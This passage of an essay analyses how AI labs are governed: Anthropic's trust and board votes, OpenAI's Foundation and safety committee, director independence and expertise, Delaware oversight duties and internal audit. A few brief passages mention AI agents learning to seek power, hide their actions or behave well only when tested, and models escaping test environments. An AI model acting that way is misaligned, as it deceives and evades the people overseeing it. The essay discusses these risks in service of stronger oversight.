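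Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. According to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace all the directors chosen by ordinary shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and that the trust will run it after that.

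### Counting the votes to replace the chief executive

Under the usual rule in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a board acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting. With all seven of Anthropic's directors present, replacing Dario Amodei as chief executive would take four votes. The four directors the trust elects could do this on their own, but only if they were unanimous. If one disagreed, the other three would have to win over Razavi or Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

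When loops described the board on 7 October 2026, the trust had three directors on it, not four, because its appointee Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The three were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other directors were the two Amodeis and Razavi.

| Who attends the meeting | Votes needed | Trust-elected directors |
|---|---|---|
| A full board of seven | 4 | 4 |
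| All six directors in office on 7 October 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| The same six, except Dario Amodei | 3 | 3 |

With six directors present, the three from the trust would need one more vote to remove Amodei as chief executive. If he had to leave the room because the decision concerned his own job, they could remove him alone. The charter in force at the time allowed the chief executive to break a tie, except where he had a conflict of interest, as he clearly would here. A tie would still leave him in his job, because the proposal would lack a majority.

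Amodei could use the tie-break on most other questions. If the three trust-elected directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, he could have decided the matter in his own favour. The majority that Anthropic announced in April therefore lasted only until Kreps left in May, though the trustees could have restored it at any time by filling one seat. They may have done so since, in which case this count is out of date. The tie-break may also have changed, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing.

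If their own directors will not act, the trustees can remove any of the four and elect someone else, though this is slower. If only two of the four wanted a new chief executive, the trustees could replace the other two, provided they could find candidates willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute.

If the board replaced Amodei as chief executive, he would still be a director, because shareholders elect directors and the founders control the vote for his seat. He could take part in the next board meeting, including any vote on his successor, unless the board excluded him because of a conflict of interest.

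### Can Anthropic override the trust?

Critics have long worried that the trust's power lasts only as long as others tolerate it. In its original account, Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to be made by agreement between the trustees and the board or stockholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

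By early October 2026, Anthropic still had not published the trust agreement, which made these provisions hard for outsiders to judge. According to loops, the charter contains no way for shareholders to override the trust, so the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Fortune describes a paper that is more favorable to Anthropic's structure than to OpenAI's but also finds that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust.

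Since the listing, the founders have been best placed to end the trust, provided all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders' own votes are not enough and the staff act as a second check, though perhaps a weak one. Employees depend on the founders for their jobs and own shares themselves, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with its chief executive against the board.

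Requiring all seven founders to agree to dissolve the trust is a stronger protection, because any one of them can refuse, whereas four can decide an ordinary shareholder vote. A refusal would be most likely if the founders had fallen out, which is also when the trust would probably have the most to do. If they stayed united behind the chief executive, the requirement would do little to protect trustees who wanted to replace him.

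Anthropic justifies the override by saying that the trust is an experiment. This argument deserves some weight, because the trustees choose one another, own no shares and answer to no electorate. If future trustees turned out to be reckless or incompetent, someone would need a way to remove them. But two of the seven founders are the company's chief executive and president, so the people with a say in the override include the managers the trust is supposed to check.

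Critics also complain that the trust has never visibly opposed management, and there is no public record of the trustees removing a director or objecting to a decision. Disagreements might stay private because, by Anthropic's description, the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders as well as choosing directors. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The company must also notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then object privately through their directors, though they have no direct vote on releases.

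The lack of public conflict is therefore weak evidence either way, because trustees who quietly persuade management to change course would look the same from outside as trustees who agree with everything. The vacant seat is more telling. The trustees needed nobody's permission to fill it, but they left it open for more than four months. There may have been a good reason, such as a slow search for someone without conflicts of interest, but a body whose main power is choosing directors should be quick to use it. Anthropic was not always clear about that power. When it announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had elected him, and loops had to work it out by elimination.

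On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but Anthropic created the trust for a time when its chief executive might not mean such a promise. Anthropic would answer its critics better by publishing the trust agreement and the voting agreement, because outsiders could then see how much support it takes to overrule the trustees.

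### Founder control at Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta and SpaceX have much simpler arrangements, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk hold most of the votes. Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, so he controls Meta while owning only about an eighth of it. Each founder can decide who joins or leaves his company's board. Other shareholders cannot change the rules without the founder's consent, but they can sue if they think he has treated them unfairly.

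One safety advantage of founder control is that a single person is clearly responsible. If Meta releases a dangerous model, regulators, courts and journalists know who could have stopped it. At Anthropic, they would have to work out whether the fault lay with the managers, the directors, the trustees who elected most of the directors, or the founders who elected the rest.

A founder in control can also withdraw a model within hours or spend billions on better safeguards, even at a large loss, and shareholders who object cannot replace him. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its Class F share. It told investors that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warned them that its structure could lead to decisions that lower the value of their shares.

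The third advantage is that nobody else can claim to be in charge. During the dispute of November 2023, OpenAI had two interim chief executives, Mira Murati and Emmett Shear, in the five days before Altman returned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but investors and employees had the practical power to reverse the decision. A company in that state is badly placed to deal with a dangerous model or any other problem. This could hardly happen at SpaceX, where Musk holds both kinds of power.

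These advantages all depend on the founder's judgement, and no one can correct it if it fails. The Straits Times cites Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had raised the issue at annual meetings for years, and the company had pushed back. The activists could not have won a vote without Zuckerberg's support. A more independent board might also have ignored them, since ordinary boards often resist activists, but at Meta they had no way to elect directors who took the complaint more seriously.

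Anthropic's seven founders share control, so a founder who lost his judgement would need three others to go along with him before he could use the Class F share. This is safer than relying on a single founder, but perhaps not as safe as relying on seven independent people, since the founders left OpenAI together, two of them are siblings, and the group has never split in five years.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

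DeepMind's founders tried to set up separate oversight after selling their company. Google bought the London lab in 2014 and agreed to create an ethics board as part of the deal, but never disclosed the board's members. From about 2015, DeepMind's leaders talked with their staff about gaining more autonomy.

Parmy Olson described the negotiations in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. DeepMind's founders believed no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. One of their proposals was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. DeepMind hired an outside lawyer, and its staff drafted ethical rules meant to keep its technology out of autonomous weapons and surveillance.

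The talks lasted for years and failed. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told his staff that the talks were over. Instead, a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's research. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind.

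Alphabet, Google's parent company, now chooses the lab's leaders and can replace them or reorganise the lab at will. Alphabet's own board also supervises a search engine, an advertising business and other businesses. The lab has no separate board that an outsider worried about a particular model could appeal to.

Google had understandable reasons to refuse. It was paying for the research, and DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone. A separate legal body might have stopped Google from using the results, or slowed the merger with Google Brain while Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. A large parent also has security teams, lawyers and auditors that an independent lab would have to hire. Google could also reasonably argue that a listed company with an established board was at least as accountable as a new body whose members DeepMind's founders might have picked.

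DeepMind's leaders negotiated from a weak position because Google already owned the lab and its researchers depended on Google's money and computers. Hassabis and his colleagues could have threatened to leave, but they would have had to start again without either. OpenAI began as a charity, and Anthropic created its trust while its founders could still write the terms. Anthropic's later investors knew about the trust when they bought their shares. A lab that wants an independent body to appoint its directors should set up that body before taking outside money.

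### Choosing among the four arrangements

| Lab | Who appoints directors | Who removes them | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's directors, who also choose their own successors | The Foundation's directors | The Foundation's board, with the attorneys general involved where the 2025 agreement applies |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four; the founders control the vote for three | The trust for its four; the founders for the other three | The trustees with the board or stockholders; or all seven founders with a majority of voting shareholders |
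| Meta and SpaceXAI | The founder | The founder | In practice, the founder |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet | Alphabet |

OpenAI and Anthropic guard against a chief executive picking his own supervisors better than the other labs do. Anthropic's trust has the advantage that its trustees do not also sit on the company's board. Most of OpenAI's Foundation directors do, so they would have to remove themselves to replace the board. OpenAI is better protected against a change in the rules, because its managers and investors cannot remove the Foundation by a vote alone. Anthropic could add similar protection by requiring an outside body's consent to dissolve the trust.

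None of the five labs lets an outsider choose a director. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's directors picked the first members of bodies that now choose their own new members, so an early bias could last for decades. A lab could let a scientific academy or a group of universities fill one or two seats. The outside body might choose badly, or pick someone famous who never reads the board papers, and a lone director could easily lose every vote. But that director would not owe the seat to anyone at the company and would get the same information as the other directors.

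## Choosing directors who are both independent and technically able

Few people are both independent of a lab and technically able to oversee it. People mostly learn to judge frontier models, the most capable AI models, by working on them, and most of that work happens inside a few companies. Someone who can tell whether researchers tested a safeguard properly has therefore usually worked for a lab, owns shares in one or hopes to work with one.

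Suppose the researchers in the earlier example report that their safeguards block 97 per cent of attempts to misuse the new model for hacking. A director with no technical background may find that reassuring, but an expert would ask how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The expert might also ask who wrote the test attacks and whether they were as good as a real criminal's.

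### Where directors could come from

The lab's own head of research knows the most, but she works for the chief executive, owns shares and would be judging her own team's tests. Protecting such managers from dismissal, as Fama and Jensen suggest, would make her job safer, but she would still own shares and be judging her own team's work. The board can question her without giving her a vote, and she would probably be more useful in that role than as a director.

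Academics are used to finding fault with other people's experiments, and their salaries don't depend on a product launch. However, they rarely see unreleased models, so their knowledge can be months out of date. They may also be less independent than they look, because labs hire their students and fund research in their field. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work that includes model safety. Even a safety researcher who receives none of that money might hesitate to annoy such a large funder.

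Former employees know how the company makes decisions and whom to ask about a suspicious result, though this knowledge goes out of date quickly. They may also still own shares or have close friends on the staff. Some left because they thought the company was reckless, which makes them tougher overseers but lets management dismiss their objections as an old grudge.

Regulators and other officials who have tested models for a government can compare several labs, and they are used to demanding documents that companies would rather not share. Few people have this experience because governments began this work only recently. Officials who hope for a board seat may go easy on the labs while still in office, and those who join a board cannot use what rival labs told the government in confidence.

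Executives from other industries know how to question a budget, run an audit and replace a senior manager. Some, such as Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, who joined Anthropic's board, come from businesses where safety mistakes can kill people. But these executives seldom know enough to challenge a test result, and they usually have a large company to run, which may also be one of the lab's customers.

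A board could combine directors with different strengths instead of looking for one person with every quality. An academic or former official can examine the evidence, while an executive who has dismissed senior managers before can help the board act on it. This works only if they trust one another, because the executive may have to vote against a launch without fully understanding the argument for doing so.

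### What bank boards showed in the 2008 crisis

Banks are a useful comparison because outsiders also find their business hard to judge, and because other people bear much of the loss when a large bank fails. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, some commentators blamed directors who knew too little about finance, according to *So Much for Expertise*, a note by the law firm Cooley on research into the question.

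German companies have a supervisory board that excludes top managers, so every bank had some separation between oversight and management, but the board members' knowledge of banking varied greatly. Hau, Radach and Thum report in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) that banks with more competent boards had lower average losses. Other research on the financial crisis found that banks whose outside directors had more financial experience were less likely to fail and received less bailout money.

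Minton, Taillard and Williamson recorded the financial expertise of each independent director at American commercial banks, savings institutions and investment banks from 2003 to 2008. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it.

They suggest that the experts understood the risks and took them because shareholders stood to gain. Suppose a bank has $10 million of shareholders' money and $90 million of deposits, which the government guarantees. It can make a bet with an equal chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. On average the bet loses $5 million. But the shareholders gain $20 million if it succeeds and lose only their $10 million if it fails, because the government covers the other $20 million. On average, they make $5 million. A director who understands banking and works for the shareholders may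 therefore favour the bet, while a less expert colleague might turn it down out of caution.

Both findings can be true. The German comparison may mostly show what happens when directors lack basic knowledge, while the American one may mostly show what knowledgeable directors do when shareholders profit from risk. The findings also come from different banking systems and measure different things. In either country, a bank that planned to take more risk might have recruited experts to help manage it, in which case the experts did not cause the risk.

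The evidence on independence is also mixed. A comparison of banks in the G8 countries found that those whose audit and risk committees were more independent did better in the crisis. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that standard governance measures, including board independence, did little to explain banks' results. In their study, banks did better when the chief risk officer, the executive who tracks possible losses, reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. For these banks, the risk officer's reporting line seems to have mattered more than the number of independent directors.

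There is still little research on bank boards. *Boards of Banks* (2026) says the calls for regulation after the financial crisis were based mostly on "circumstantial and anecdotal evidence". Bank boards drew criticism again in 2023, when the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that its directors had failed to hold senior leaders accountable.

These studies don't support predictions about how often an AI lab's board will stop a dangerous model. But Minton and colleagues' explanation applies quite easily to AI labs, because people outside a lab bear most of the harm if its model helps criminals, much as the government bears a bank's losses. An expert director who owns shares could fully understand the danger and still vote for the launch. A lab that recruits experts should therefore also look at what they own and whom they have to serve.

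### Who sits on OpenAI's boards

OpenAI has recruited a wide range of directors, but few specialize in AI safety. After Christiano's appointment in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had eleven directors, nine of whom were also voting members of OpenAI Group's board. Most of the biographical details in the table come from Inside Philanthropy. The business ties come from a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regard OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public.

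| Foundation director | Background | Role on the Group's board | Business tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning | Observer | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Observer | Appointed after the review |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Voting director | Invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
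| Bret Taylor, chair | Software executive | Voting director | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Software executive | Voting director | Runs Quora, a major customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Voting director | None |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor, former head of the Gates Foundation | Voting director | None |
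| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, formerly at Sony | Voting director | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Voting director | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Voting director | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Voting director | BNY is a customer |

Neither of the two safety researchers has a vote on the Group's board. Several of the nine voting members understand software well. D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer, and Nakasone led America's military cyber operations. But building a website or defending a network is different from judging whether a model behaves well only because it detects that researchers are testing it.

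The two newest voting directors, Vélez and Vince, joined in July 2026 as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock-market listing. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said Vince would chair the audit committee. He may also be useful on safety, because the OpenAI Foundation lists chief risk officer among his jobs at Goldman Sachs, and a good risk officer is used to telling colleagues to stop even when they are making money.

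The number of these directors counted as independent varies by source. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires most of the Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, but the Group's board decides whether any other relationship could compromise their judgement, so it can treat a customer or a former employee as independent. Before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI's *Our structure* described every Foundation director except Altman as independent, whereas Not For Private Gain reported business ties for six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined.

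A business tie doesn't always give a director reason to favour a launch. Vince's bank buys OpenAI's models but would also suffer if one of them helped criminals break into banks, so he has reasons to want both good products and strong safeguards. Taylor's position is harder to defend because he chairs both boards and his own company sells chatbots that run on OpenAI's models. A delay could leave that company with a worse product to sell.

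### Why the boards overlap, and how far the rules separate them

OpenAI gave most directors seats on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group to avoid "fragmented governance". The concern is reasonable, because if the boards had no members in common, the Foundation would know only what the Group told it, and the two could spend months arguing over who was in charge. Directors who attend both boards' meetings already know what the company plans to do.

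However, the overlap between the boards makes the Foundation's power over the Group less useful. If all eleven Foundation directors voted, Kolter and Christiano could win a majority against the Group's management only if at least four of the nine directors who sit on both boards joined them.

Kolter's position is a partial remedy. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) said his research includes automated ways to test how robust AI models are, which is close to the safeguards question in the launch example. He chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can order safety measures up to halting a release.

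The agreement with California bars the SSC's chair from sitting on the Group's board but allows him to attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He receives everything the Group's directors regularly get, and any additional information they receive about safety and security. As an observer, he can warn the directors before they vote, but he doesn't share responsibility for the Group's commercial plans. He told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had.

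OpenAI also had to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, within a year of the restructuring in late October 2025. The official descriptions of this duty differ slightly:

- The agreement with California requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. NFP is its abbreviation for the non-profit.
- The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) refers to at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the Group's board.
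- OpenAI's own description has a second Foundation director "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board and observing the Group's.

Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's description, because he and Kolter make two. Whether he satisfies California's is less clear. If "current" means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, he doesn't count, and one of the directors from that time had to give up a seat on the Group's board. If it means anyone who is a director at the deadline, he does. OpenAI's word "transition" fits the stricter reading better, since Christiano never had a vote on the Group's board to give up.

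The stricter reading would not change the voting much, because three Foundation-only directors would still need three others to reach six votes out of eleven. But the stricter reading would reduce the number of people who have to supervise themselves, which seems to be the rule's purpose. California and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how they interpret the rule.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

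Christiano is unusually well qualified to judge technical evidence about safety. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He also did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. After leaving OpenAI he founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and later worked for the American government on testing frontier models, including for risks to national security.

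His career also shows why independence is hard to define for such experts. He used to work for the company he now oversees and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so he has had ties to two competing labs. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention in its announcement whether he still owns any OpenAI shares from his time there. OpenAI could easily disclose this, and should, because even a small holding could now be worth a great deal.

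In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of people permanently losing control of AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years. That implies roughly 6 per cent a year in the second and third years, so he expects the risk to grow. He described the figures as subjective beliefs and did not claim a precise model behind them.

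He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, and could then speed up the research that improves them. He thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. He also argues that labs train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may teach them to seek power or hide what they have done when this earns more. If progress suddenly sped up, researchers would have less time to fix such behaviour, and a failure would do more damage.

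Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he says joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. A safety committee needs at least one member who does not have to be persuaded that a disaster is possible. A critic might say that Christiano made up his mind about the danger before seeing the company's evidence, but he has changed his estimate as the technology has advanced.

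He may face more pressure from the opposite direction. Someone who believes that AI could soon kill most people, and that he can reduce the risk from inside a lab, has a strong reason to stay. Each time he loses an argument, he may decide to save his resignation for something more serious. He may also be especially easy to persuade that waiting lets a more careless rival get ahead.

He is also keeping a government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Department of Commerce. There he will take no part in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI. This stops him from testing his own company or its competitors for the government, but CAISI also loses one of its most experienced people for its central work.

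These recusals cover only his government work, and the announcement describes none at OpenAI, where conflicts could still arise. For example, the SSC might have to decide how much to tell CAISI about a dangerous result, and Christiano would have a role in both organisations. He may also know things about rival labs from his government work that he has no right to use at OpenAI. A published list of the committee matters he will avoid would help outsiders judge how well OpenAI has handled these conflicts.

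### What one expert can and cannot change

An expert may contribute most by asking for evidence that management did not think to provide or preferred not to provide. Kolter testified in a 2026 court case that the SSC had formally asked for model delays twice, and that its requests for information or more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. The committee had to know which data were missing to make those requests.

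Staff may also take an expert more seriously. In 2023, OpenAI's employees told the directors that they lacked the competence to oversee the company, and that complaint would be hard to make about Christiano. Engineers may be more willing to bring him a half-formed worry, since he can understand it without a long explanation and is less likely to overreact.

But Christiano has only one vote on the committee. In November 2025 the SSC consisted of Kolter and three people who also sat on the company's board. If all four are still members, Christiano is the fifth, and those three can outvote the two researchers. He can explain why a test result is alarming, but the others may be unwilling to ignore the commercial damage or may think the danger too speculative to act on, even though their duty on safety questions is to the mission alone.

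Christiano also can't see everything the company does. The agreement with California gives its detailed information rights to the committee's chair, so Christiano's access as an ordinary member and observer depends more on what OpenAI chooses to give him. His expertise in alignment also doesn't necessarily make him a good judge of whether a model could help someone make a virus, so a committee that covers both subjects needs more than one kind of scientist.

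A single expert can make a committee worse if the other members approve whatever the expert approves, because management then has only one person to convince. Having both Kolter and Christiano on the SSC reduces this danger, because the other members can watch them disagree. Non-experts can also ask simple questions that specialists forget, such as what the company would do if its main safeguard failed over a weekend.

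Christiano's reputation could make OpenAI look safer before he has changed anything. He seems aware of this, since he asked the public to judge every lab by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### What a committee needs besides experts

Fan and Nguyen propose that AI start-ups should have to set up a board committee on safety and security. The committee's members would also need enough time for the work. Every member of OpenAI's committee is a part-time director. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company and Christiano has a government job. A member who gave the committee one day a week would have about 50 days a year for all of OpenAI's models, incidents and policies. Labs should agree a minimum number of days with each member and pay for that time in cash, not in shares whose value depends on the next launch.

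Paid staff could do much of the reading and checking between meetings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. It may have oversight staff it hasn't announced. But when Bret Taylor was asked in court whether the Foundation employed people to research AI safety, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd way to describe the Foundation, because its committee is supposed to supervise the company's safety work.

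OpenAI already has the means to fix this. Its agreement with California requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. But borrowed employees would still have to go back to managers they had criticised, so the SSC should use some of the Foundation's own money to hire a few people who work only for the committee. Even three or four researchers could rerun an important test or read the raw results before a meeting.

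The committee also needs advisers whom management did not choose. California's Attorney General can hire experts to review certain major transactions and charge the Foundation for them. The SSC would benefit from a similar right to hire a lawyer, a biologist or a security firm at the company's expense without asking its chief executive. Directors who serve on both boards currently get even their yearly training, which covers whom they owe their duties to, from the Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

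Terms of office affect how willing members are to take unpopular positions. Anthropic's trustees need their colleagues to reappoint them every year, which gives them a reason to avoid quarrels with each other. A single term of about five years, with removal only for serious misconduct, would give an expert more freedom to object. It would also make the lab keep a bad choice for longer, and five years is a long time in AI, as Christiano's departure from OpenAI in 2021, before it had launched ChatGPT, illustrates.

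A lab could limit that problem by staggering the terms, so that every year or two an expert seat opens for someone with more recent experience. It could also bar members from taking a job or contract with the lab for two years after they leave the board. Some good candidates would refuse a seat with that restriction, especially younger researchers with few other potential employers, so the lab would probably have to pay members more.

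## Getting information to the board

Directors can only judge the evidence that reaches them, however well they understand the technology. Helen Toner found out about ChatGPT's release from Twitter in November 2022. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that this showed how quickly labs make decisions under competitive pressure.

When she told the story in May 2024, Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and that a law firm's review had found the old board did not act out of concern about product safety. His statement did not address how the directors had heard about ChatGPT. Managers may honestly have thought ChatGPT too minor for the board, because it gave the public a new way to use a type of model that OpenAI had already been offering to customers for months, and the company called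 it a "research preview".

If that was their judgement, it was a poor one, because ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history. The directors could not correct it, since they did not know there was anything to discuss.

### The legal minimum

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors to make some effort to stay informed. The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting important information to them. He also thought that a claim that directors had failed in this duty was possibly the hardest kind in company law to win.

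Delaware's Supreme Court clarified the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases a shareholder has to show bad faith rather than carelessness, meaning roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

Nearly all such claims failed at an early stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products containing listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years. The board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report on food safety, and its minutes recorded no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers did tell the board about operations. The Delaware Supreme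 Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors appeared to have made no effort to monitor it themselves.

Two years later a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board, too, had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular reports on it. Management briefed the directors on production and costs but raised safety only when it chose to. Boeing's internal safety reviewers reported to managers, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. Managers knew of weaknesses in the software that later pushed both aircraft into a dive, but the directors did not hear about them. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors largely accepted the chief executive's assurance that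 the aircraft was safe, and the second crash followed in March 2019.

At that stage, the judge had to assume these allegations were true, and no trial tested them. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with relevant safety experience and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

A Delaware court would probably treat dangerous model behaviour as central to an AI lab in the same way. But shareholders seldom win these cases, because directors can usually defeat a claim if the company had a reporting system, even a poor one. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers' networks. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but two committees were responsible for it, and the judge distinguished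 a weak system from having none. SolarWinds had not broken a law either, and Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk.

The duty also protects the company and its shareholders rather than the people a lab's model might harm. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. If criminals used a lab's model to shut down a hospital, the patients would get nothing from such a case. At OpenAI, the Foundation is one of the shareholders that could sue, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves.

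In 2023, a court ruled in a case about McDonald's that senior executives also have a duty of oversight. A head of safety who sees a serious warning in her own area has to report it upwards. This could matter more at a lab than the directors' own duty, because she is far more likely than they are to see the warning.

### Briefings from management

Directors get most of their information from the chief executive and a few senior colleagues. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these executives may tell part-time directors what they want to hear.

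Honest summaries lose information too. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and NASA's engineers had to advise managers on whether it had done serious damage. One of their slides had a reassuring title about past tests. At the bottom, in small type, they noted that the foam was about 640 times the volume of the pieces tested. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. The accident's investigators thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

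A direct line between staff and the board can help warnings get through more than making each manager slightly more conscientious. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning must go through four managers to reach the board, and each passes it on clearly 70 per cent of the time. It would arrive 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Adding a direct line that works half the time would raise that to 62 per cent, if the two routes fail independently. Improving each manager's rate to 75 per cent instead would raise it only to 32 per cent.

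A board can also remove some of management's discretion over what to report by listing in advance what directors must see. The list might include every failed safety test, every exception to the testing rules and every time a model gets out of its test environment, with the most serious cases due within a day or two. Managers could still argue that something did not count as a failure, and the board would need to update the list often as new dangers appeared. Directors should also meet the head of safety regularly without the chief executive, because she may tell them things she would not put in a document the chief executive has to approve.

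### An internal audit team

Schuett proposes that AI labs give their boards an internal audit team, which checks whether a company's ways of managing risk work. The team's head reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, and is independent of senior management. Banks and most listed companies already have such a team.

Schuett recommends the Three Lines Model. In the first line, the people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks. In the second, specialists in areas such as security and compliance help them and challenge their decisions. In the third, internal auditors check both groups and tell the board how far to trust what it hears. At the lab in the earlier example, the head of safety would report that the safeguards blocked 97 per cent of attacks. The auditor might add that the same team had built the safeguards and written the attacks, so the figure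 was probably too high.

Schuett suggests several things for auditors to look at:

- They could check how the lab decides which dangerous abilities to test for, in case it has left one out.
- They could sit in when researchers discuss results, because people who want to launch a model may explain away a bad one.
- They could try to find out whether test results predict how a model behaves in ordinary use.
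- They could examine whether the lab really follows its published safety policy or just ticks the boxes.

When Schuett wrote, none of the leading labs seemed to have an internal audit team, although he had only public information. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is mostly correlational, and financial auditors work from detailed standards that have no agreed equivalent for deciding whether an AI model is safe.

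Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down and that its value depends on the people doing it. Senior managers can also win the auditors over, which may be the most serious risk at a lab, where an auditor could earn far more by moving to a research team. The audit committee should therefore decide the head auditor's pay and dismissal. A board can also receive so many reports that the directors stop reading them properly. A three-page report on what the auditors distrust would be more useful than a 300-page report on everything they checked.

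### Reports from staff

Unlike auditors, who visit occasionally, a team's members are there every day. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking for protections that included an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board. According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, the signers included seven former and four current OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it had a good record of holding products back until they were safe.

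California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes some way towards what they wanted. It requires large labs to give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report a substantial danger to the public, and it forbids labs to punish them for reporting. The lab must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every three months, leaving out any whom a report accuses.

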